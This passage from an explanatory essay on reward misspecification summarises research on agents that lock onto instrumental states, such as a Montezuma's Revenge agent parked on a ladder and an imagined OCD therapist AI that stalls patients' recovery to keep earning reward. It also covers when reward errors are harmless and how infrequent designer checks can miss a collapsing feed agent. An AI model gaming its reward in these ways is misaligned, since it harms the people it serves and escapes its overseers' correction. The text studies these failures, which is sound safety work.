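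The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst it can do. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for that state would have the same effect, even though the proxy reward for the terminal goal would still be about a hundred times as large. This is because the agent can collect the small reward at every step but has to wait about a hundred steps between visits to the terminal goal.

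Rewards learned from people's choices are especially likely to contain this mistake. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A common way of learning rewards assumes that people choose what is immediately rewarding, so it attributes the value of the expected health to the vegetables themselves. In an experiment on the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists washing their hands for a minute. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist might keep asking for one minute and never build up to longer periods.

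Their theorem applies only to the three-state world. They expect similar trouble where the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay in an unpleasant but promising state. The therapist's employer would probably notice that patients weren't recovering and correct the reward, though the agent might then settle on another intermediate step.

### Errors that do little harm

Some errors in a reward make hardly any difference, and a few help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning. In their simplest model, the training pressure on an answer is

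pressure = current probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

If an answer wrongly receives a reward that is still below average, the model generally doesn't learn to give that answer. A wrong reward also has little effect on training if the model was very unlikely to give the answer to begin with.

Errors in the reward can help when training would otherwise get stuck on a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the model starts with a 1% chance of giving the best answer and a 30% chance of giving the mediocre one, the average reward is −0.44. Training then pushes the model toward the mediocre answer about 26 times as strongly as toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the correct reward can stay stuck near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough.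 A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this delay. The proof assumes a simplified setting with a single question and unrelated answers.

They found a similar effect in a real language model that had to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting its response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. This did not always happen, and in some cases half credit worked better.

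The number of errors in a reward is therefore a poor guide to the damage they cause. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 different reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with how much the language models improved. Even when they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that were probably harmless, the correlation stayed below 0.4. But this research calls an error "beneficial" if it makes the true reward rise faster, and a faster rise doesn't protect against a catastrophe later.

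Losses can also stay small when features are correlated, as in the version of the feed where well-being always equalled engagement quality. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a proxy that correlates with its target may still be unsafe to maximise, but stronger optimisation isn't always harmful.

### Searching further, and noticing in time

Shang and colleagues reach such a different conclusion from Marklund and colleagues largely because the two papers assume different kinds of search. Training a language model, as in Shang and colleagues' paper, starts from the model's existing habits and mostly reinforces answers it already gives, so a harmful answer it would almost never produce has little influence. Marklund and colleagues' agent chooses the highest-scoring policy, however strange, so a single error in an obscure part of the reward can determine what it does.

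More training brings the first case closer to the second. In Shang and colleagues' proof, a wrongly rewarded answer must be exponentially rarer to remain harmless the longer training lasts. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) finds that when developers train a model on a reward learned from people's preferences, errors in the reward can come to dominate as they optimise harder. The evidence for modest losses is therefore strongest for systems that stay close to familiar behaviour and weaker for agents that search widely for new plans.

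People could prevent a catastrophe even then by correcting the agent. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rewards fixed in advance. They suggest that the agent could keep learning what the designer wants from her feedback, her answers and its surroundings, but they leave open when this would be enough.

How bad the loss is depends partly on how quickly it arrives. Suppose the feed agent raises revenue and quality by 0.5 each per week, and diversity and well-being can fall as low as −14. A designer who checks U every four weeks sees 19.66 in week 4 and 19.48 in week 8, both well above her baseline of 16. During week 11, U falls below 8, the catastrophe threshold for η = 0.5, and by her next check in week 12 it is −12. She would have had a clearer warning by week 8 if she had measured diversity and well-being separately, since each fell from 5.83 in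 week 4 to 3.74 in week 8.
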